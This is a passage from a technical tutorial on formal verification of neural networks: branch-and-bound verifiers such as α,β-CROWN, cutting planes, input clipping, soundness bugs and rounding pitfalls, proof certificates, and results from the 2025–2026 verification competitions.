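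2. If the bound proves the property, stop.
3. If not, run the network on the input where the bound is worst. If the real output breaks the condition, report a counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of one input or by fixing an unstable neuron on in one case and off in the other.
5. Treat each case in the same way, until the bounds have proved every case or a counterexample turns up.

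*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are special cases of branch and bound. These verifiers differ in how they compute bounds, what they split and which case they try next.

### The proof tree of the example network

The table gives the full search for "f ≤ 2.5". The splits are the same as the integer-programming solver's, and the bounds are the linear ones from the previous section.

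| Case | Upper bound on f | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | split the first neuron |
| First neuron off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | none, proved |
| First neuron on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split the second neuron |
| Both neurons on | 2·x1 | 2 | none, proved |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | none, proved |

Three of the tree's five nodes are leaves, meaning cases that need no further splits. The leaves cover the whole square, so together they prove the property.

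Disproving the property "f ≤ 1.5" requires no splits. The first bound is largest where x1 = 1, and running the network at (1, 0) gives 2.

### Why the search is complete

Fixing a neuron removes its relaxation error. As in Reluplex, there are finitely many neurons to fix, and a linear program can decide each case once they are all fixed. Splitting neurons therefore turns an incomplete bounding method into a complete verifier, provided that the verifier solves these final cases exactly.

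Splitting the input ranges does not guarantee this. The tree above proves that f ≤ 2, since all three leaves have an upper bound of 2. But if a verifier splits only the inputs, one box always contains the corner (1, 1), and the second neuron is unstable in that box no matter how small it is. If the box has sides of length d, the linear bound is 2 + d/2, which is always above 2. Input splits do work if f stays at least some fixed distance below 2, because the error in the bound shrinks with the box.

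### How α,β-CROWN bounds each case

The verifier α,β-CROWN is named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds. The α values are the slopes of the lines below the unstable neurons. The best slope depends on the case. Over the whole square, a slope of 0 for both neurons gives a lower bound of 0 on f, while a slope of 1 gives −2. If x1 is at least 0.5, a slope of 0 still gives 0, but a slope of 1 gives 2·x1 and therefore a bound of 1, which is the true minimum of f in that case.

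The β values bring the split decisions into the bounds. Suppose the first neuron is on, the second is off, and x2 is at most 0.5. Then f equals x1 + x2. Bound propagation without β puts in the largest value of each input and gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This ignores the fact that the second neuron is off only if x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Subtracting a nonnegative multiple of x1 − x2 can only raise the expression, so for any β ≥ 0:

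f ≤ x1 + x2 − β·(x1 − x2) = (1 − β)·x1 + (1 + β)·x2

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 2·x2, which is at most 1. This is the exact maximum for the case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Beta-CROWN* that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the same limits on the earlier neurons. Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the verifier takes a few gradient steps and uses the result without needing to find the best values.

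The multipliers can also be used to detect cases that contain no inputs. If x1 is at least 0.5, the two neurons can't both be off. Using the same β for both conditions gives an upper limit of −2β·x1, which is at most −β. This upper limit keeps falling toward minus infinity as β grows, so the case must be empty. Without β, such a case could remain unresolved even after the search had split every neuron. Wang and colleagues point out that branch and bound with plain CROWN is incomplete for this reason.

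### Many cases at once

Bounding a case consists mostly of matrix multiplications. All cases use the same network weights and differ only in their split decisions and adjustable parameters, so a graphics processor can bound a large batch of them together. Linear programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel this way.

The table shows averages for 100 queries about a small classifier of colour photographs, with a one-hour limit per query. BaBSR and FSB are two ways of choosing which neuron to split.

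| Bounds | Choice of neuron | Cases | Time (s) | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | BaBSR | 1,021 | 2,368 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 509,609 | 226 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 208,018 | 118 | 3% |

When both methods used the same rule to choose which neuron to split on, β-CROWN went through about 5,000 times as many cases per second as linear programming. Wang and colleagues took the linear programming results from earlier work, so some of the difference may come from the hardware.

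Many quick bounds can also do better than one slow, tight bound. On one digit classifier, a semidefinite method proved robustness for 43.4% of the images and took over 20 hours per image. CROWN without splits took 0.1 seconds per image but proved robustness for only 1%. β-CROWN with splits proved it for 70.5%, averaging 21 seconds per image. Attacks showed that no method could prove it for more than 76.5%.

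### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an added linear constraint that makes the relaxation smaller without excluding any real behaviour of the network. It can link neurons in different layers, which ordinary bound propagation treats separately. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) added such constraints to the bounds in α,β-CROWN. An integer-programming solver produces the cuts on CPUs while the GPU works through the cases. On one benchmark from the 2021 competition, this method verified twice as many properties as that year's winner. For large networks, though, the solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

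Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, instead take cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the 0-or-1 variables of the integer-programming encoding, where a = 1 means that a neuron is on. If the search proves the property with neurons 1 and 3 both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on:

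a1 + a3 ≥ 1

This cut can exclude real behaviour, but only behaviour that the search has already proved acceptable. It resembles a clause from conflict learning, but it can also tighten the bounds in cases where the search has not yet fixed either neuron. BICCOS tries to drop neurons from each cut, since a cut involving fewer neurons rules out more patterns.

BICCOS also explores many shallow trees before the main search, to collect cuts that can tighten its bounds from the start.

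### Choosing what to split

A poor split creates two cases that are each as hard as the original. In the example network, dividing x1 at 0 gives upper limits of 1.33 and 2.67, which settles one half immediately. Dividing x2 at 0 gives 2.67 on both sides and settles neither. Bunel and colleagues found input splits highly effective for small networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For images, they recommend splitting neurons because images have too many inputs to divide.

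BaBSR, which Bunel and colleagues introduced, estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. FSB (filtered smart branching) uses these estimates to shortlist neurons, then computes the bounds for each candidate's two cases. *Learning to Split* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose the neuron.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead instead of one. In Marabou, their method scores a trial split by counting how many other neurons become stable in its two cases. If the counts are a and b, the score is:

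a·b / (a + b + 1)

Counts of 5 and 5 score about 2.3, while 9 and 1 score 0.8, so the formula favours splits that simplify both cases. A trial can also reveal facts that hold without the split. For instance, if another neuron is on in both cases, it is on throughout the original problem.

Looking ahead takes time, so Davis and colleagues do it only near the top of the tree, where a bad choice affects the most cases. The gains varied widely:

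| Verifier and queries | Usual choice | Solved without lookahead | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, activation-pattern properties | BaBSR | 30 of 235 | 47 |
| Marabou, networks used in computer systems | Marabou's own | 82 of 120 | 94 |
| Marabou, digit classifier with 4 layers of 256 neurons | Marabou's own | 298 of 500 | 295 |
| α,β-CROWN, six image classifiers | FSB | 617 of 1,072 | 619 |

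The first row shows a 57% gain, but the gain depends on the settings. Changing the depth from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved from 47 to 36. In α,β-CROWN, where FSB already looks one split ahead, the main benefit was speed, and queries that needed splits took 15–24% less time on average. Lookahead can waste time on very easy queries. For example, one Marabou query went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds.

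When Akinwande and colleagues verify a controller over several time steps, their search can split either a neuron in the controller or the range of a state variable at one of the steps. Splitting a state variable's range tightens the bounds on the machine's motion.

### Splitting several neurons at once

Most bounds computed on the way down a tree of case splits are inconclusive. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to skip some of them. They search a path for its verdict boundary, the point where the bound first proves the property. Because the bound usually improves with each split, they can do this without computing it at every node.

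BMiner estimates how many splits a proof needs from the progress so far. If the bound misses its target by 10 at the start and by 6 after four splits, it has improved by 1 per split, so BMiner next tries ten splits. If that proves the case, it searches backwards for the fewest splits that would have been enough. It then works through the side branches it passed, so the proof still covers every case.

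The bound doesn't always improve, because α,β-CROWN readjusts its slopes each time. In four of the five networks that Ren and colleagues tested, over 97% of paths had a bound that never got worse, but in the fifth only 72% did. A wrong estimate wastes time but doesn't make the proof unsound.

BMiner took 17–29% less time than α,β-CROWN on average, depending on the network, and solved 385 of 500 queries, compared with 371 for α,β-CROWN. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer. Ren and colleagues ran the tests on a server with an eight-core processor. The speedup may differ on a graphics processor, which can bound many nodes at once.

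### Removing inputs that are already settled

A bound that fails to prove the property everywhere may still prove it for some inputs. On the example network, the first bound is f ≤ x1 + 2, which proves "f ≤ 2.5" wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Only the strip with x1 between 0.5 and 1 remains. There both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8·(z + 0.5), and the new bound is:

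f ≤ 0.8·(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4

This proves the property with two bound calculations and no splits.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) builds this idea into α,β-CROWN. It addresses a weakness of the usual search, which computes the limits on neurons in earlier layers only once because recomputing them for every case takes too long. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, as in the example, and updates all the neurons' limits from the smaller box. Complete clipping applies the linear constraints directly to the limits of selected neurons, which is more precise but slower. Both can also use the constraints that neuron splits add.

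The table shows the number of cases on three competition benchmarks and the total time for the properties proved. In the middle column, each case is clipped after its parent is split, which removes more inputs.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after splits | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of learned controllers (lsnc) | 142,293,985 (115 s) | 66,412,652 (98 s) | 5,334,421 (84 s) |
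| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 (281 s) | 2,557,715 (150 s) | 1,533,068 (169 s) |
| Networks used in computer systems (nn4sys) | 4,440,252 (1,581 s) | 2,300,894 (1,166 s) | 2,141,288 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases in the first row but saved only about a quarter of the time. In the last row it halved the number of cases but took 80% longer, so the number of cases is a poor measure of speed. The times without clipping come from the 2024 competition report, so hardware may account for some of the difference. Clipping proved only one more property across the three benchmarks.

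The benefit of clipping was clearer on harder control problems. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN without clipping could not prove the stability of a simulated quadrotor within three days. The proof took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. For a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

Clipping and cuts also work together. The next table gives the number of properties proved about image classifiers, and its last column gives the most that any sound verifier could prove.

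| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With cuts | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

### Closing in from both sides

Every run of the network also gives a lower bound on the maximum. On the example network, f(1, 0) = 2 and the first upper bound is 3, so the maximum lies between 2 and 3. An ε-global search narrows this gap until it is at most ε, a tolerance chosen in advance, or until one of the two bounds is enough to prove or disprove the property.

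*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses β-CROWN for the bound and a nonlinear optimiser to find actual inputs on which the network does badly. For the optimiser, it writes each neuron's sum as z = p − q, where p and q are nonnegative and p·q = 0. At least one of them must then be zero, so p equals ReLU(z). *E-Globe* also uses the activation pattern of the worst input found to help choose splits.

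On 100 colour photographs at a radius of 0.03, the optimiser came within 0.003 of the true worst value on average, compared with 0.204 for a standard gradient attack. The attack needed about 0.002 seconds, while the optimiser could take up to 30 seconds. Li and colleagues illustrate the full search on a single hard query and compare its speed with integer programming, so the results don't show whether it beats α,β-CROWN.

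They class the method as incomplete because a small gap does not always settle a property. With ε = 1, the search on the example network could stop after narrowing the maximum only to between 2 and 3, which doesn't decide whether f ≤ 2.5.

### The order of work and the meaning of a timeout

α,β-CROWN tries the quickest methods first. It starts with an attack, since one bad input settles the query. It then computes bounds without splits, and begins branch and bound only if the query is still open. In Davis and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, about a third of the 617 queries that the standard version solved needed no splits.

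If the search runs out of time, the verdict is "unknown", but the unfinished tree still contains valid results. Suppose the search on the example network stops after the first split. It has proved "f ≤ 2.5" wherever the first neuron is off, which is half of the square, so any counterexample must lie in the other half. The highest upper bound among the cases also holds for the whole region. Here it is 3, so an engineer who can accept "f ≤ 3" already has a proof.

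The share of cases settled is not the probability that the property is true. It is also a poor guide to how much work remains, because a single open case with 40 unstable neurons could still split into 2^40 cases, or about a trillion.

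## Checking that a verifier's verdict is right

A verifier can report "proved" and still be wrong. It may contain a bug, or its rounding errors may hide a violation. The proof may also hold for the model file but not for the deployed program, because the two don't compute exactly the same thing.

In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025) consider bugs inevitable in verifiers, which have more than 20,000 lines of code. Rounding can also make a proof fail in practice, even when the verifier has no bugs.

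### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so an addition may have to round its result. In standard double precision, for instance, 2^53 + 1 rounds to 2^53, and the order of a sum can change the answer:

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0

(2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1

Someone could change the example network to output f + 1 − d, where d is this sum. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the output equals f and never exceeds 2.5. If the deployed program adds in the first order, d is 0 and the output at (1, 0) is 3.

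Carefully designed verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up, so that their intervals always contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that these intervals can still miss the result the deployed program computes. For example, a verifier that adds 512 ones, then 2^53, then −2^53 gets 512 without any rounding, so its interval contains only 512. A program that starts with 2^53 and adds each 1 separately rounds back to 2^53 every time, so it ends with 0 after adding −2^53.

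The intervals a verifier computes are reliable if it uses the deployed program's precision and rounding rules and adds numbers in the same order. But that order is often unknown, and on parallel hardware it can change from run to run. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the deployed program still rounds.

### Proofs that fail on deployed networks

Szász and colleagues hid sums like these in a classifier of handwritten digits. Depending on how the computer evaluates the sums, the network either labels digits normally or mislabels almost all of them. On a graphics processor running PyTorch, one such network was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it processed ten at a time.

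They then ran ten verifier configurations, including several based on β-CROWN, on 100 images. All ten missed two of the hidden behaviours. A change between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic triggers one, and a rare order of addition triggers the other. The precision failure did occur, but the other failure remains only a possibility because the rare order never occurred in the eight software and hardware settings they tried.

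They also tried a network that other researchers had designed in 2021 to cause numerical errors in verifiers. Three tools that use an optimisation solver, including the integer-programming verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, gave wrong verdicts on it. All the tools that relied on bound propagation and could run the test passed it.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an ordinary network, rounding matters mainly for inputs very close to the boundary of the property, though Szász and colleagues cite work that produced adversarial inputs just by reordering operations.

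Sometimes the verifier checks a substitute for the original network. A learned database index can be a tree of small networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Kaulen and colleagues report that verifiers handle this selection step badly, so the designers of the nn4sys benchmark trained one larger network to replace the tree. A proof about the replacement does not apply to the original index.

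### Disputed counterexamples in the 2025 competition

When one tool in the competition reports "proved" and another reports "violated", the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample. If the counterexample does break the condition, they count the "proved" verdict as incorrect. In 2025 they found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that came within 10^−6 of breaking the condition.

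| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN and nnenum | 0 | 0 |

All the additional errors are "proved" verdicts, because each tool's count of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as its error count rose. Some of these proofs may still be right, so the second column may mix false proofs with true ones that hold only narrowly. On the example network, "f ≤ 2" is true, but the point (1, 0) counts as a counterexample when a tolerance is allowed, because f equals 2 there.

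Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the condition with no tolerance when run in a specified version of the software. If its output only comes within 10^−4 of a violation, the tool that found it still earns its points, but the proof stands. The specified software also rounds, so a borderline case could still come out differently with other software.

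SobolBox has the most errors because it relies on sampling, so its "proved" verdicts are not proofs. It treats the range of outputs it has found as the full range, although the true range may be wider. If it found no output above 1.98 on the example network, it would report "f ≤ 1.99" as proved, even though f reaches 2. Its search would easily find the maximum of such a simple function, but it can miss a narrow peak in a larger network.

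Other tools mix sound and statistical methods. NNV usually computes sound bounds, but for large networks it can switch to conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

The competition's error counts also include faulty counterexamples. In 2026 the new tool Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reported a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, a verifier built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had no incorrect results. That is encouraging, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer.

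### Test questions with known answers

In 2023, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of image transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with 26 small networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples.

They build each network as follows:

1. Generate random inputs with random labels, and draw a box around each.
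2. For half of the inputs, choose a point near a corner of the box to be the counterexample.
3. Train the network to give that point the wrong label, by a margin of only about 0.01.
4. At the same time, train it to give the right label to every point that an attack finds in the box, including those from the last 300 rounds of training.
5. Attack the finished network with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second set of attacks. Keep only the counterexamples that no attack finds.

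The remaining counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy tiny regions. In two of the networks, the nearest correctly labelled point was on average less than 0.001 away. A verifier's initial attack usually misses these counterexamples, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and if it reports "proved", it has a bug.

The test exposed false proofs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly reported all nine false properties as proven when splitting neurons. A bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds, caused this. The network contained average pooling, which replaces each window of values with its mean. The library's code treated the step from one window to the next as always equal to the window's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed.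 The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right if they share code.

Marabou wrongly claimed to prove 19 of 20 false properties of two transformers and all ten false properties of a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with part of the Gurobi solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown. None of the tools gave a false proof on the networks that used only ReLUs and standard layers without pooling.

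SAT-ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino, tests whether verifiers miss solutions that exist or report ones that don't. It turns 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, into ReLU networks whose inputs stand for the formulas' true-or-false variables. For example, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" fails and 0 if it holds. The network's first output reaches 1 only if every clause holds, and its second is positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. The verifier must determine whether some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

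Verifiers still make mistakes on both SoundnessBench and SAT-ReLU. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded eight incorrect results for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN on SoundnessBench. On SAT-ReLU, they recorded 14 for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, and one for CORA.

### Certificates that a small program can check

Testing a verifier on questions with known answers helps find bugs, but it doesn't confirm the verdict on a new question. To allow that verdict to be checked, the verifier can write a certificate as it searches, which a much simpler program, the checker, can confirm. Users then have to trust the checker instead of the verifier.

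Marabou's certificates consist of a tree of cases and, for each final case, instructions for combining linear constraints into a contradiction. Suppose the query on the example network is "f > 2.5" and both neurons are on. The constraints include:

f = y1 + y2, y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1

Adding the three equations gives f = 2·x1, and doubling the last constraint gives 2·x1 ≤ 2. So f is at most 2, which contradicts f > 2.5. The certificate only needs to contain the multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2. Finding them may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

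*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that the checker needs no division, which makes it less prone to numerical problems. If a rounding error led Marabou to a false proof, the check fails at one of the final cases and the user gets a warning. The drawback is that the proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A way to give every true property a short proof would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces proof size by 37–82%.

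The program that checks a verifier's proofs can also have errors. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that also uses rounded arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote that checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, and proved the new version correct.

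### One proof format for several verifiers

Duong and colleagues designed a format for proofs that several verifiers can produce. A proof in this format lists the final cases of the search. For "f ≤ 2.5" on the example network, the proof would list the three leaves of the proof tree in the previous section.

The checker first confirms that the listed cases cover every possibility. It then encodes each case exactly, as a mixed-integer program, and uses a solver to confirm that the case contains no counterexample.

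*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes a checker of about 800 lines and tests it on 400 true properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons. With 1,000 seconds for both the proof and the check, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 properties, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. Much of that gap comes from Marabou's slower search. In a fairer comparison, on 54 properties that Marabou had proved, the longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the new one.

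Proof size depends on the verifier. The median NeuralSAT proof had 36 cases, each leaving many neurons undecided, while the median α,β-CROWN proof had 180 simpler ones. The largest proofs had over 10,000 cases.

Unlike Marabou's certificates, these proofs don't include the reasoning for each case, so the checker has to solve each case again using Gurobi. A false proof could pass if Gurobi made a mistake. The paper suggests using several solvers as a safeguard. The format also records only neuron splits, and the tests left out ACAS Xu, where verifiers usually split the inputs.

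In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose shorter certificates with two parts. One proves the property for a smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. They expect this to save space and time but have not yet measured the savings.

The competition's organisers hope eventually to require certificates for every "proved" verdict. Even a perfect certificate would cover only the model file and would usually assume exact arithmetic, so it would not detect the deployment failures that Szász and colleagues demonstrated.

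### Before relying on a verdict

An engineer who needs to rely on "proved" can take these steps:

- Find out which method produced the verdict. Sampling and statistical methods do not give a proof, even if the tool prints the same word.
- Give the verifier some false properties, using networks with the same types of layer and the same settings. A tool that "proves" f ≤ 1.99 on the example network has a bug.
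- Check a certificate with a separate program. If the verifier can't produce one, run a second verifier that doesn't share the first one's bounding library or solver.
- Prove slightly more than necessary. If the limit is 2.5, a proof that f ≤ 2.4 leaves room for ordinary rounding differences, though not for sabotage.
- Run a strong attack on the deployed program, since a failure there matters whatever the verifier reported about the file.
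- Compare the program's outputs with the model file's on many inputs, using the real hardware, precision and batch size, and repeat the comparison whenever one of these changes.

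## Estimating the cost, and which networks are within reach

The size of a network is a poor guide to whether a proof will finish. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but only 123 of 200 queries about two transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each.

### Why some queries must be hard

A standard hard problem called 3-SAT starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each clause joins three parts with "or", and each part is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Anyone can turn such a formula into a query about a ReLU network, much as the SAT-ReLU benchmark does:

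1. Give the network one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The negation of the variable is then 1 − x.
2. Add one neuron for each clause, ReLU(1 − p − q − r), where p, q and r are the values of its three parts. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds.
3. Let the first output y1 be 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons. It reaches 1 only if every clause neuron outputs 0.
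4. Add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable, and let the second output y2 be the total. Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
5. Ask the verifier whether any input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

Such an input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Without step 4, setting every input to 0.5 would make every clause neuron output ReLU(−0.5) = 0, so every formula would appear to have a solution.

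A formula with v variables and c clauses needs only c + 2v hidden neurons, so translating it into a network is quick. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Anyone who knows the right activation pattern can use one linear program to confirm that a counterexample exists, so the search for a counterexample is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete.

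Checking all 2^300 patterns of an ACAS Xu network (about 2 × 10^90) at a trillion per second would take more than 10^70 years. But NP-completeness is about the worst case as networks grow, and does not imply that any particular network is hard. The SAT-ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, yet Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 queries correctly, with a limit of about 100 seconds per query.

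### What makes a query easy or hard

A search only has to split the unstable neurons. If 270 of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network are stable throughout a region, at most 2^30 (about a billion) patterns remain, and good bounds rule out most of those in large groups. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries. PyRAT, which computes bounds with zonotopes and splits cases, took 1 to 3 seconds on each of the first 45.

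ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes networks harder to verify by adding unstable neurons without changing the function computed. For example, a neuron whose sum z always lies between 1 and 3 is stable and outputs z. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable, so linear bounds are no longer exact. On 120 queries that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN settled all 120 and PyRAT settled 94. SuperSimple, which runs an attack and computes bounds but never splits cases, settled 52.

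Across the main track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,982, so bounds without splits were enough for roughly a quarter of the properties α,β-CROWN proved. The share is probably higher in ordinary use, because several image benchmarks exclude queries that simple bounds could prove.

For a given network, a larger region usually makes a proof harder, until the region contains a counterexample that an attack finds quickly. But how the network was trained can matter more than the size of the region. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, a certified training method that mixes interval and adversarial losses. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

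| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

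The networks trained for a radius of 8/255 left fewer images undecided than those trained for 2/255. This is partly because the 8/255 networks misclassify over 40% of the images before any perturbation, and those images need no proof. Training for a larger radius also pushes the weights harder towards values that give tight bounds.

At 2/255, the undecided images leave open which network is more robust. The standard network has a higher certified accuracy than the wide one, 66% against 60%, but if every undecided image turned out to be robust, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%. The 2,994 undecided images alone account for about 35 days of running time if run one after another.

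Queries also get harder as more inputs vary, because splitting the inputs becomes impractical, and as layers are added, because the bounds get looser. Difficulty also depends on the limit in the property. On the example network, one pass of linear bounds proves "f ≤ 3.5", but proving "f ≤ 2.5" takes two splits.

No formula predicts running time from these factors. An engineer can get a rough estimate by computing bounds once, counting the neurons that remain unstable, and then running the verifier on a random sample of the queries with a short time limit. The share left undecided gives some idea of how many of the remaining queries will be hard, but not of how long the hard ones will take.

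### The 2026 competition

The organisers presented the latest results on 24 July 2026. They ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three machine types and supplied its own settings. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. The table shows the top seven tools.

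| Tool | Score, out of 2,400 | Queries settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |

The ranking depends partly on how many kinds of network a tool supports. Bright settled more queries than NNV or CORA, but it handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. Penalties for incorrect results also affect the ranking. NeuralSAT settled 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP benchmark queries but scored zero because it also gave 86 incorrect results.

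α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when seven tools competed. Kaulen and colleagues list NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third, followed by CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. The benchmarks change from year to year, so the totals do not measure progress.

### Why parameter counts mislead

The next table lists some of the 2026 benchmarks in order of their largest network.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
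|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | Lyapunov function falls at every step | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ten safety properties | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | robustness at ε = 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | robustness at five radii | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | robustness | 160 of 200 |
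| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | limits on error, monotonicity | 194 of 194 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | output above or below a limit | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | label stays the same | 18 of 18 |

The parameter count has little relation to the last column, because each parameter is a fixed number and multiplying by a fixed number adds no uncertainty. Splits come from unstable neurons and other nonlinear steps. In the lattice networks, many of the weights are zero and only two inputs vary, so even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, gave the right answer to all 32 queries. VGG16 took more time, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per query. When only a few of its input pixels vary, most of its neurons probably stay either always on or always off throughout the region.

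Even tiny networks can be hard to verify. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about the 275-parameter quadrotor network, though the time limit was under 30 seconds per query.

The types of operation a network uses also affect how hard it is to verify. The traffic-sign networks restrict many of their weights and activations to −1 and 1, using a function that jumps from one value to the other. No tool proved any property of these networks, and all 36 of α,β-CROWN's results are counterexamples.

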